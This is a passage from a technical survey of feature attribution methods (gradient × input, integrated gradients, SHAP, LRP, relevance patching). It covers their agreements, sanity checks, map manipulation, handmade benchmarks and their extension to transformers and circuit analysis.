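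This is consistent with the success of gradients on small changes. In every ReLU network, the slopes at an input inside a region predict changes in the output exactly within some distance. But no single distance works for all ReLU networks, and a user can't work out the right distance from the slopes alone. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for piecewise-linear functions if the user already knows where the regions are. They also suggest reporting a radius with the gradient, and a limit on how much the gradient varies within that radius. In the running example, the border is 2/√5, or about 0.89, from (1, 1). A developer could report the slopes (2, 1) with that radius, and the user could then predict the output exactly for any change smaller than 0.89.

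Günther and colleagues count only what an explanation lets the user rule out with certainty, so an explanation that makes some behaviour very unlikely may still be uninformative. But an explanation can qualify as informative by ruling out something of no interest to the user. They regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data. They are concerned with uses where people need to rely on the conclusions, such as legal decisions.

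### When a zero justifies dropping a feature

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that discarding a feature can be a mistake even when its average is exactly zero. They construct a function of two features on data that form a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP score is zero at every point of the ring.

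The trick uses inputs that never occur. To compute the scores, SHAP combines the first feature of one data point with the second feature of another, and many of these combinations lie off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to choose outputs for these off-ring inputs that cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

The solution is to compute the scores at the artificial combinations too. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP score is zero at all of these combinations if and only if the function does not depend on that feature anywhere among them. They also prove that if the average score over the combinations is small, removing the feature has only a small effect. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, regardless of its accuracy.

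The test is safe, but it can keep inputs that the network could do without. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. The running example could then do without x1, because ReLU(3x2 − 1) gives the same output on every real input. After the shuffle, x1 and x2 differ and x1 gets nonzero scores, so the test would keep it.

### Rankings across equally good models

Correlated features raise another problem, which concerns the choice of model rather than the behaviour of one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have three properties at once when features are strongly related:

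- faithful: if a feature has a higher importance score than another in a given model, it ranks higher
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce
- complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other.

A "complete" ranking here places one of any two features above the other; the term is unrelated to scores summing to the change in output. The theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. A ranking that is both complete and stable must put the same feature higher for both models, which contradicts the scores of one of them.

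The running example shows how such models arise. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, these two networks make identical predictions on every real input:

ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1)

ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1)

At (1, 1), gradient × input gives (2, 1) for one network and (1, 2) for the other. Both attributions are correct, since the networks differ on other inputs, such as (1, 0), where they output 1 and 0. But the data give no reason to prefer either network, and which one training finds may depend on chance.

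Caraker and colleagues measured how often this happens on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They trained 50 boosted decision tree models and ranked the features in each by average absolute SHAP score. Two measurements of cell nuclei, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Using the same test data for every model, instead of different data for each, reduced that number to 102.

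Neural networks were less stable, with 380 of the 435 pairs above the 10% threshold. Random error in the SHAP approximation explains little of this. When Caraker and colleagues recomputed the scores of one fixed network 20 times, only 47 pairs exceeded the threshold, and the order of perimeter and area never changed.

They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the average difference is too small to trust. On artificial data, averaging over 25 models brought the disagreement within correlated groups below 1%. For perimeter and area, though, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. Averages of 50 never disagreed, but the study had only 50 models, so presumably there was only one such average to compute.

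The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what users can infer from a model's scores about its behaviour, so it would hold even if training always produced the same model. Caraker and colleagues take the scores as given and ask whether their order stays the same after retraining. They mistakenly describe the earlier result as a proof that no method can have both completeness and linearity, but IG and Shapley values have both. Their notion of faithfulness is also narrow, because a ranking can match a model's IG scores perfectly and still mislead a user about what happens when a feature changes.

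Averaging over models gives information about the data and the training method. It does not explain why one particular model refused an applicant a loan, because that model may rely on a feature that the average model hardly uses.

### Why the input is in its region

Even exact slopes with exact borders leave something out. The regional slopes describe how the network computes its output once the activation pattern is fixed, and they do not explain why the input has that pattern. Sometimes that is the most important part of the decision. Take a network in which x2 acts as a switch, with both features between 0 and 1:

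r(x) = ReLU(x1 − ReLU(1 − 2x2))

If x2 is at least 0.5, the inner unit is off and the output is x1. If x2 is 0, the output is 0 for any value of x1. At (0.8, 1), the output is 0.8 and the slopes are (1, 0), so gradient × input gives (0.8, 0). It attributes nothing to x2, although setting x2 to 0 would reduce the output to 0. X6 has the same role in the six-feature model of Amoukou and Brunel, where it determines which of two formulas applies but appears in neither.

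Methods with a baseline do give the switch, x2, some credit. With a zero baseline, IG gives (0.51, 0.29) and baseline Shapley values are (0.4, 0.4). But these scores do not show that x2 is a switch. A linear model with weights of about 0.64 and 0.29 gets the same IG scores at this input, yet lowering x2 from 1 to 0.5 reduces its output from 0.8 to about 0.66, while the output of r stays at 0.8.

The inequalities that OpenBox reports come closer to an explanation. For r at (0.8, 1) they are x1 > 0 and x2 > 0.5, and the second is the condition for the switch. In a large network the inequalities are much harder to read. Gaines and Bi show that a region has on average up to two neighbours per input feature. For an image of 10,000 pixels, that means an average of up to 20,000 inequalities per region, each of which may involve every pixel. To find out which pixels caused an inequality to hold,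 a user would have to attribute the z of the corresponding unit to the pixels, and in a later layer z is also the output of a piecewise-linear network.

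## Agreement between methods and tests against the model

Some attribution methods agree for purely algebraic reasons, so the second map adds no information to the first. This is a problem for users who don't trust a single attribution, because they often run several methods and rely on whatever all of them highlight.

### Agreement by algebra

On a ReLU network, gradient × input and the ε rule of LRP give equal scores whatever the weights are, provided that ε is negligible and the denominators include the biases. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the scores describe the model's behaviour well, because the two methods would agree even if the scores described it badly.

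For the switch network r at (0.8, 1), gradient × input, the ε rule and the feature scores of full-gradients all give (0.8, 0), even though setting x2 to 0 reduces the output to 0. Their agreement is not independent evidence that x2 can be ignored, because all three methods perform the same calculation. In a ReLU network without biases, the same is true of IG and DeepLIFT Rescale with a zero baseline.

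Published results can contain this kind of double counting. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. In the part that uses a linear model, SHAP, IG and a third method give identical scores, so all three have the same correlation with effect size, 0.256. The paper counts four significant results from eight tests on the linear model, but three of them are this same correlation.

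Algebraic agreement between methods is still useful for checking software. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured infidelity, the error in using attribution scores to predict the output after large changes to the input. Gradient × input and LRP had identical infidelity on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, their infidelity was 625.75 and 616.78 respectively, probably because of a difference in implementation.

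### Agreement between different methods

IG and gradient × (input − baseline) are different calculations, so their agreement can be informative. For feature i, the scores differ by

(x_i − x′_i) · (average slope on the path − slope at the input).

If the function is nearly affine between the baseline and the input, its slopes barely change along the path, so gradient × input and integrated gradients give similar scores. Similar scores do not prove that the function is nearly affine, however. For example, 2ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) has slopes of 0, 2 and 1 on successive thirds of the path from 0 to 3. Their average is 1, the same as the slope at the input, so both methods give a score of 3 even though the function is far from linear. The same match across thousands of features would be a remarkable coincidence, so agreement on all of them is good evidence that the function is nearly linear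 along the path.

The methods are guaranteed to agree on a network without biases when the baseline is zero, so their agreement there is unsurprising. On the ordinary image networks that Hesse and colleagues tested, the methods differed so much that close agreement would have been informative.

Comparing occlusion with baseline Shapley values tests whether the features' effects add up when they are removed. With two features, the two methods' scores for each feature differ by half the interaction between the features. If the two methods agree with each other and with IG and the gradient, the choice of method hardly matters for that input and baseline. This agreement gives no information about inputs away from the points where the methods evaluated the model.

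Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Methods may also agree because they share a factor. Gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT all multiply by the input or its difference from the baseline, and on images that factor alone can make their maps look alike.

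### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether an attribution depends on what a network has learned. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the attribution maps before and after. The main version randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output down, until all the weights are random. Another version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others.

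The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. This network has memorised the shuffled labels and does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity of two maps by rank correlation (with and without the signs of the scores), by the similarity of their edge directions, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images.

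The plain gradient passed both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights changed.

Gradient × input and IG maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores with the original scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On the digits, an analyst could easily have mistaken the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for genuine explanations.

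### Why the outline survives

To find out where the outline came from, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially when the image had many zeros.

A simple example shows how strong this effect is. In one image, 80% of the pixels are black (0) and the rest are white (1). Two unrelated random vectors, whose entries are equally likely to be positive or negative, are each multiplied by this image. In both products, every black pixel scores 0 and every white pixel has a nonzero score. The absolute scores therefore have a rank correlation of about 0.98, while the signed scores have a correlation of about zero because the signs of the white pixels are random. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same split between absolute and signed scores in Inception v3.

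Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace the outlines in an image. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights over the nearby positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform part of the image, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient changes, even without training. Taimeskhanov and Garreau count this kind of edge detection among the faults of gradient × input.

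### What the randomisation tests miss

A method whose maps stay the same when the weights change cannot explain what the weights do, so the tests can disqualify a method. Passing them is weak evidence that a method is right. Later papers found reasons why a reasonable method might fail them.

Some of the failures came from how the maps were processed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that IG passes the weight test if the signs of its attributions are kept. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) traces the failures of IG, gradient × input and DeepLIFT on images to the input multiplier, which does not depend on the model. Other failures came from the task, because a trained and a random network may both respond to the only object in an image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for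 Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

Binder and colleagues also show that the weight test rewards noise. One factor in the SSIM of two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If a method outputs random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is this factor. Random noise therefore gets close to the best possible score while explaining nothing. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why they do so well.

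They also object that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so a correct map should give the grass a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, so a correct map should not have changed completely.

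They found almost the opposite ranking when they blurred parts of each image in order of attribution score and measured how fast the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and IG. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop LRP, and the test has its own problem because the network never saw blurred images in training. Even so, the conflict shows that neither test alone can rank the methods.

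More recent papers treat randomisation as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of the image network VGG16 and reports that maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, barely change, with rank correlations close to 1. It presents the test as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the criticism of it. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), which studies networks that plan delivery routes, combines a randomisation check with tests of faithfulness and of stability across training runs. The gradient, IG and DeepLIFT differed by at most 0.02 in how often changing the top-scoring stop altered the network's decision, yet they highlighted different kinds of features.

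### Rules that ignore the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many more methods fail the weight test, including the z+ rule of LRP, and explained why. (They also found a bug in the 2018 code for guided backpropagation that had kept its maps identical for the early layers. With correct code, it still ignored the last layer.)

The z+ rule passes relevance only to inputs that contribute positively, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, it becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). If it all starts on the second unit, it is (0.496, 0.504) after three layers, which is nearly the same.

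Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the scale or sign of the attribution map. The map therefore cannot explain the predicted class, which the last layer determines. On VGG16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical.

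Convergence was measured on 200 images and three networks by starting the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and checking how closely the results aligned. The α-β rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, despite its negative part. Much larger values of α and β prevented convergence but made the maps noisy.

Gradient × input and the ε rule do not have this fault. The regional slope W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 is also a product of matrices, but its weights can be negative, and a product of matrices with mixed signs need not converge. For instance, repeated rotation keeps two perpendicular vectors perpendicular. DeepLIFT also avoids the fault because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged too.

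This may help explain why the z+ rule produces clean pictures and does well in tests that remove parts of an image. A map that highlights the main object can identify pixels whose removal lowers the score, even if the map would be the same for any other class. The result rules out z+ maps in deep networks as explanations of why one class beat another, but it doesn't show that gradient × input explains this correctly.

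### Rewriting a map through the input

The tests so far change the network, but Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed only the input in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They looked for an image that was almost indistinguishable from the original and had almost the same output, but whose attribution map matched a target they chose. In one example, the altered photograph of a dog had the map of a cat.

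Their program starts from the original image and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce

‖new map − target map‖² + γ · ‖new output − old output‖²,

where γ sets the balance between the two aims. A ReLU network poses a difficulty because its slopes are constant within each region, so small steps give no hint of which direction would change the map. They therefore ran the search on a softplus version of the network and then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

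The attack worked on VGG16 for all six methods tested, with 100 images each. Every image kept its classification, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. The methods included gradient × input, IG and the z+ rule. The ε rule was not tested separately, but the result for gradient × input applies to it too.

The geometric reason is easiest to see in max(x1, x2). The inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are close together and both give an output of 1. The points where the output is 1 form two lines that meet in a corner at (1, 1), with one input on each side. The gradient is perpendicular to these lines, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Gradient × input and IG with a zero baseline both jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Baseline Shapley values, which use only outputs, barely change, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

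In a deep network, the inputs with a given output form a surface made of many flat pieces, and the gradient can turn sharply along it. Dombrowski and colleagues show that the gradient's direction can turn by at most the largest curvature of the surface times the distance travelled along it. This curvature is infinite at the kinks of a ReLU network, but in a softplus network it is at most proportional to t, the sharpness in the earlier formula for s_t.

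The proposed remedy is to compute the map on a softplus copy of the network with t around 1, while the original network makes the predictions. For max(x1, x2), written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, gradient × input with t = 1 gives about (0.50, 0.49) at one point and (0.49, 0.50) at the other. On VGG16, smoothing recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. Smoothing the network has a similar effect to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, but needs only one backward pass. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still attack it, but with less success.

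After smoothing, the scores no longer describe the original network exactly. In the running example at (1, 1), the true slopes are (2, 1), but the softplus version with t = 1 has slopes of (1.76, 0.88). The manipulated maps were correct in the sense that the slopes really were different at the new input. The attack shows only that a map may not hold for an almost identical input.

### Networks with known answers

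A more direct test is to build a network whose workings are known and compare the scores with the right answer. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this a white-box check. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built such networks by hand, each around one kind of behaviour, and worked out the expected scores by setting inputs to a baseline. The table gives the mean squared errors:

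| Behaviour | Gradient × input | IG | DeepLIFT | Shapley values (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

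The benchmark does not include LRP, but LRP's ε rule would have the same errors as gradient × input on networks that use only ReLU.

In the second row, three methods agree but are all wrong. Dejl and colleagues illustrate the cause with ReLU(0.9x1 − x2) at (1, 1). The unit is off at the input and all along the path from (0, 0), so gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT all give (0, 0), even though removing x2 would raise the output to 0.9. Baseline Shapley values are (0.45, −0.45), which shows that the two inputs have opposing effects. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on the same task, the errors of IG and DeepLIFT fell to about 0.06, close to the 0.068 of Shapley values, while the error of gradient × input was still 0.108. They suspect that training spreads these opposing effects over several units, so that fewer gradients vanish.

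The correct attributions in such a benchmark depend partly on its designers' choices. When one feature sets another's weight, Shapley values reasonably give some credit to the feature that sets it, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Tests on handmade networks can show that a method fails on a certain mechanism, but not how often trained networks use that mechanism.

The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. Captum's version of DeepLIFT gave large scores to some features that could not affect the output of one network. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting it reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

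For trained networks, the alternative is to control which features of the training data predict the answer. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds. With both gradient × input and IG, about 95% of a convolutional network's attribution fell on the shape when the backgrounds gave no clue to the answer. The share fell to about 50% when they did. The maps therefore responded to a large change in what the network had learned.

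Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found hardly any response in a similar experiment. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark, since their accuracy score (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

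The watermarked area got about twice the average importance in all the networks, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. If attributions revealed this reliance, the area should have scored much higher in the first networks than in the second. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 64% of the variation for IG and 67% for the ε rule, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% and 3%.

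Much of this comes from multiplying by the input. The watermark brightened the pixels, and bright pixels had high values. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding so that bright pixels had low values, the ε rule gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. IG did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training.

The result is less damning for two reasons. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which discards the signs that had distinguished trained from random networks in the 2018 tests. A network may also use an uninformative watermark, for example to subtract its effect from the image of the animal underneath, in which case the watermark should receive some attribution.

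The result still undermines a common way of finding faults in models. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues saw LRP highlight a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and took this as a sign that the model relied on it. Supporting that inference requires a comparison with a model for which the watermark was uninformative. In the cat and dog experiment, such models produced almost the same maps.

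## What carries over to transformers and smooth activations

Current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by a vector. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so most of the equalities between attribution methods do not hold for them. Three components cause these failures, and each invalidates a different step in the earlier proofs.

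Smooth activations replace ReLU. A common one is SiLU, also known as Swish, defined as f(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid. Its slope varies continuously with z, so there are no regions with constant slopes. The proof that the ε rule equals gradient × input also no longer applies, because it requires f(z)/z to equal the slope, and for SiLU the two differ.

Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of token vectors. A softmax computes the weights from how well the tokens match. Unlike the masks in a ReLU network, these weights shift with almost any change in the input. They multiply vectors that also depend on the input, so the layer is not affine even locally.

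RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, while LayerNorm subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves either result unchanged. The theorem of Hesse and colleagues assumes that doubling the input doubles the output, so removing the biases no longer makes IG equal to gradient × input.

Normalisation is especially bad for gradient × input. If scaling the input never changes the output, the scores sum to zero. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), which sum to 1.98, but the gradient × input scores for that sum are (0.14, −0.14). Real LayerNorms add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the scores at the layer's input then sum to only a tiny fraction of the total at its output, about a millionth for a variance of 1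 and a constant of 10⁻⁶.

Attention distorts the total less. For example, if two tokens have the values 2 and 1, and the softmax of these values sets their weights, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 1.73, but the gradient × input scores are (1.86, 0.07), which sum to 1.93. Ali and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the covariance between the tokens and the matching scores that determine their weights.

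Integrated gradients (IG) doesn't rely on the steps that fail without piecewise linearity. Its scores still sum to f(x) − f(x′), but the path from x′ to x no longer splits into finitely many segments with constant gradient, so programs have to approximate the integral by sampling gradients along the path.

### The running example with SiLU

For SiLU, f(z)/z is simply σ(z), which stays between 0 and 1. The huge scores that the ε rule gave with sigmoid and softplus units therefore cannot occur. The slope is

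σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)),

which ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1. At z = 2 the ratio is 0.88 and the slope is 1.09. At z = −2 the ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so the ε rule and gradient × input can even disagree about the sign of a score.

If SiLU replaces ReLU in the running example, the output at (1, 1) is 1.76 and the output at (0, 0) is −0.27.

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
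| Gradient × input | (2.18, 1.09) | 3.27 |
| ε rule, ε → 0 | (1.76, 0.88) | 2.64 |
| IG, zero baseline | (1.35, 0.68) | 2.03 |

The ε rule assigns −0.88 to the bias, so its attributions, including the bias's, sum to the output, 1.76. Gradient × input attributions do not sum to the output here, even with the bias included.

### Freezing the factors

Ali and colleagues repair gradient × input by treating the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass. This takes one extra command per layer to stop the software from differentiating a number it has already computed. Later work does the same for activations. When σ(z) is held constant, SiLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number, and gradient × input becomes the ε rule.

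The frozen model has the same form as a ReLU network with a fixed activation pattern. For two hidden layers of SiLU units without biases,

f(x) = W3 S2 W2 S1 W1 x,

where the diagonal matrices S1 and S2 contain the values of σ(z) in place of the ones and zeros of the masks. Attention and normalisation add more fixed matrices. There is no intercept, so the scores sum to the output.

Many open language models have no biases in their linear layers. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the repair to six model families, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. The frozen map reproduced the models' output vectors with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision and 10⁻³ at 16-bit precision, whereas the ordinary derivatives did not reproduce them. Ali and colleagues found that small discrepancies remain in models with biases. *Revisiting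 LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers also give no relevance to the encoding of each token's position, so the token scores alone do not sum to the output.

Requiring the scores to sum to the output does not determine which factor of a product to freeze. For example, x1·x2 at (2, 3) is 6. Freezing x1 gives the scores (0, 6), freezing x2 gives (6, 0), and splitting the output equally gives (3, 3). All three sum to 6, while gradient × input gives (6, 6), which sums to 12. The same choice arises in the gated layers of models such as Llama, which multiply a SiLU output by a second linear function of the same input. Golden freezes the whole SiLU output, whereas *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) splits the relevance equally between the two factors.

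Under equal splitting, the scores again depend on how the network implements a function, as they do in DeepLIFT. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network that multiplies x1 and x2 first gets the scores (6, 6, 12), but one that multiplies x2 and x3 first gets (12, 6, 6). The paper also compares two attention networks built to compute the same function in different orders, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

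### Should attention be frozen?

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object to freezing the attention weights because the parts of the model that compute them then receive no relevance. Their method freezes the normalisation factor but linearises the softmax at the current input. A softmax gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so a bias term absorbs part of the relevance. For products, the method splits the relevance equally between the factors.

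One test removed a text's tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two output curves. Another measured how often the highest-scoring token lay in the annotated answer to a reading question.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, top token in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
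| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| IG | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Frozen attention and normalisation | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

The comparison may be unfair to IG, which used only 20 steps and can need hundreds on language models.

Other tests favour freezing the attention weights. You et al. measured how well attribution scores correlated with occlusion scores on BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with frozen attention, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for IG. On longer reviews, frozen attention and AttnLRP were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 60 cases where a language model had chosen a wrong token, and found the two approaches comparable.

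The case for freezing the normalisation factor is much clearer than the case for freezing the attention weights. Ali and colleagues started from empty texts, added words from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On one set of film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalisation factor raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. On another set, freezing only the attention weights slightly lowered the score.

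### What the frozen map cannot predict

Golden calls these models "locally linear", but they are so in a weaker sense than ReLU networks. A ReLU network's slopes stay the same throughout a region, while the frozen map is exact only at the input where its factors were computed. Golden says explicitly that the map does not hold even near that input. Reproducing the output at a single point is also a weak test, because infinitely many vectors a satisfy a·x = f(x).

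The frozen map is not the model's gradient, so it can get the effect of a small change wrong. When a SiLU unit's input z rises from −2 to −1.9, the unit's output falls by 0.009. The true slope predicts this fall, but the frozen factor of 0.12 predicts a rise of 0.012.

For a single unit, the frozen factor gives the exact change in output when z goes to 0, because σ(z) is the average slope between 0 and z. This may be why frozen factors do well in tests that remove parts of the input. The calculation is not exact across a whole network, because removing one token also changes the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors that it holds fixed.

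Freezing those factors also leaves their values unexplained, much as a region's slopes don't explain its activation pattern. If a word matters only because it directs the model's attention to another word, freezing the attention weights gives the first word a score of zero, even though removing it could change the answer.

### Relevance patching

Researchers also use these methods to find which components inside a model produce a behaviour. The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a run on another prompt and measures how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each component, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient. Attribution patching is gradient × (input − baseline) with activations as the features and their values on the other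 prompt as the baseline.

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same formula but takes the gradient with frozen factors. Jafari and colleagues, who introduced it, tested it on 100 pairs of prompts of the form "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", which the model should continue with A. The second prompt in each pair swapped the names. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with activation patching, for the outputs of the feed-forward layers (which contain the activation functions) and for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output).

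| Model | Feed-forward, attribution patching | Feed-forward, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The widely quoted increase from 0.006 to 0.956 is the most extreme case. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model Jafari and colleagues tested, RelP was better than attribution patching but still not very accurate. For the outputs of attention layers, plain gradients were often accurate already, and on GPT-2 Small they did slightly better than RelP (0.979 against 0.962). These experiments did not freeze the attention weights, so the gains on the GPT-2 models came entirely from how RelP handles normalisation factors and activations.

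Researchers now use RelP to narrow the search for important neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies it to the neurons involved in matching verbs to their subjects, and treats its scores as hypotheses about which ones matter. This is sensible because activation patching can then check the short list directly. The list can be quite short. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradient-based attribution to find a set of about 100 neurons that was enough to control subject–verb agreement.

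### IG in circuit analysis

A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Edge attribution patching scores each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output between two prompts by the gradient at the receiving component. A single gradient often gives a poor estimate of a connection's effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between these scores and activation patching (R² = 0.27), and the scores were about twice as large as the real effects. The output curved between the two prompts, so the gradient at one end overestimated the total change.

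The opposite error occurs when the gradient at the original prompt is close to zero, as in the saturated networks of earlier sections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this with EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at m points between the two prompts' token vectors. In theory, this takes m times as long. *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) give the same reason for using EAP-IG.

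The completeness of integrated gradients does not carry over to EAP-IG scores for internal components. The path is straight for the token vectors, but activations deeper in the model can change at a varying rate along it. Suppose an activation h grows as α² as α goes from 0 to 1, and the output is h². The average gradient with respect to h is 2/3 and h changes by 1, so the score is 2/3, although the output rises by 1. If h grew at a constant rate, the score would be 1.

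RelP can be an alternative to integrated gradients (IG) that needs less computation. Jafari and colleagues compared it with 10-step IG on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that the circuits from the two methods preserved the model's behaviour about equally well. RelP needed only two forward passes and one backward pass.

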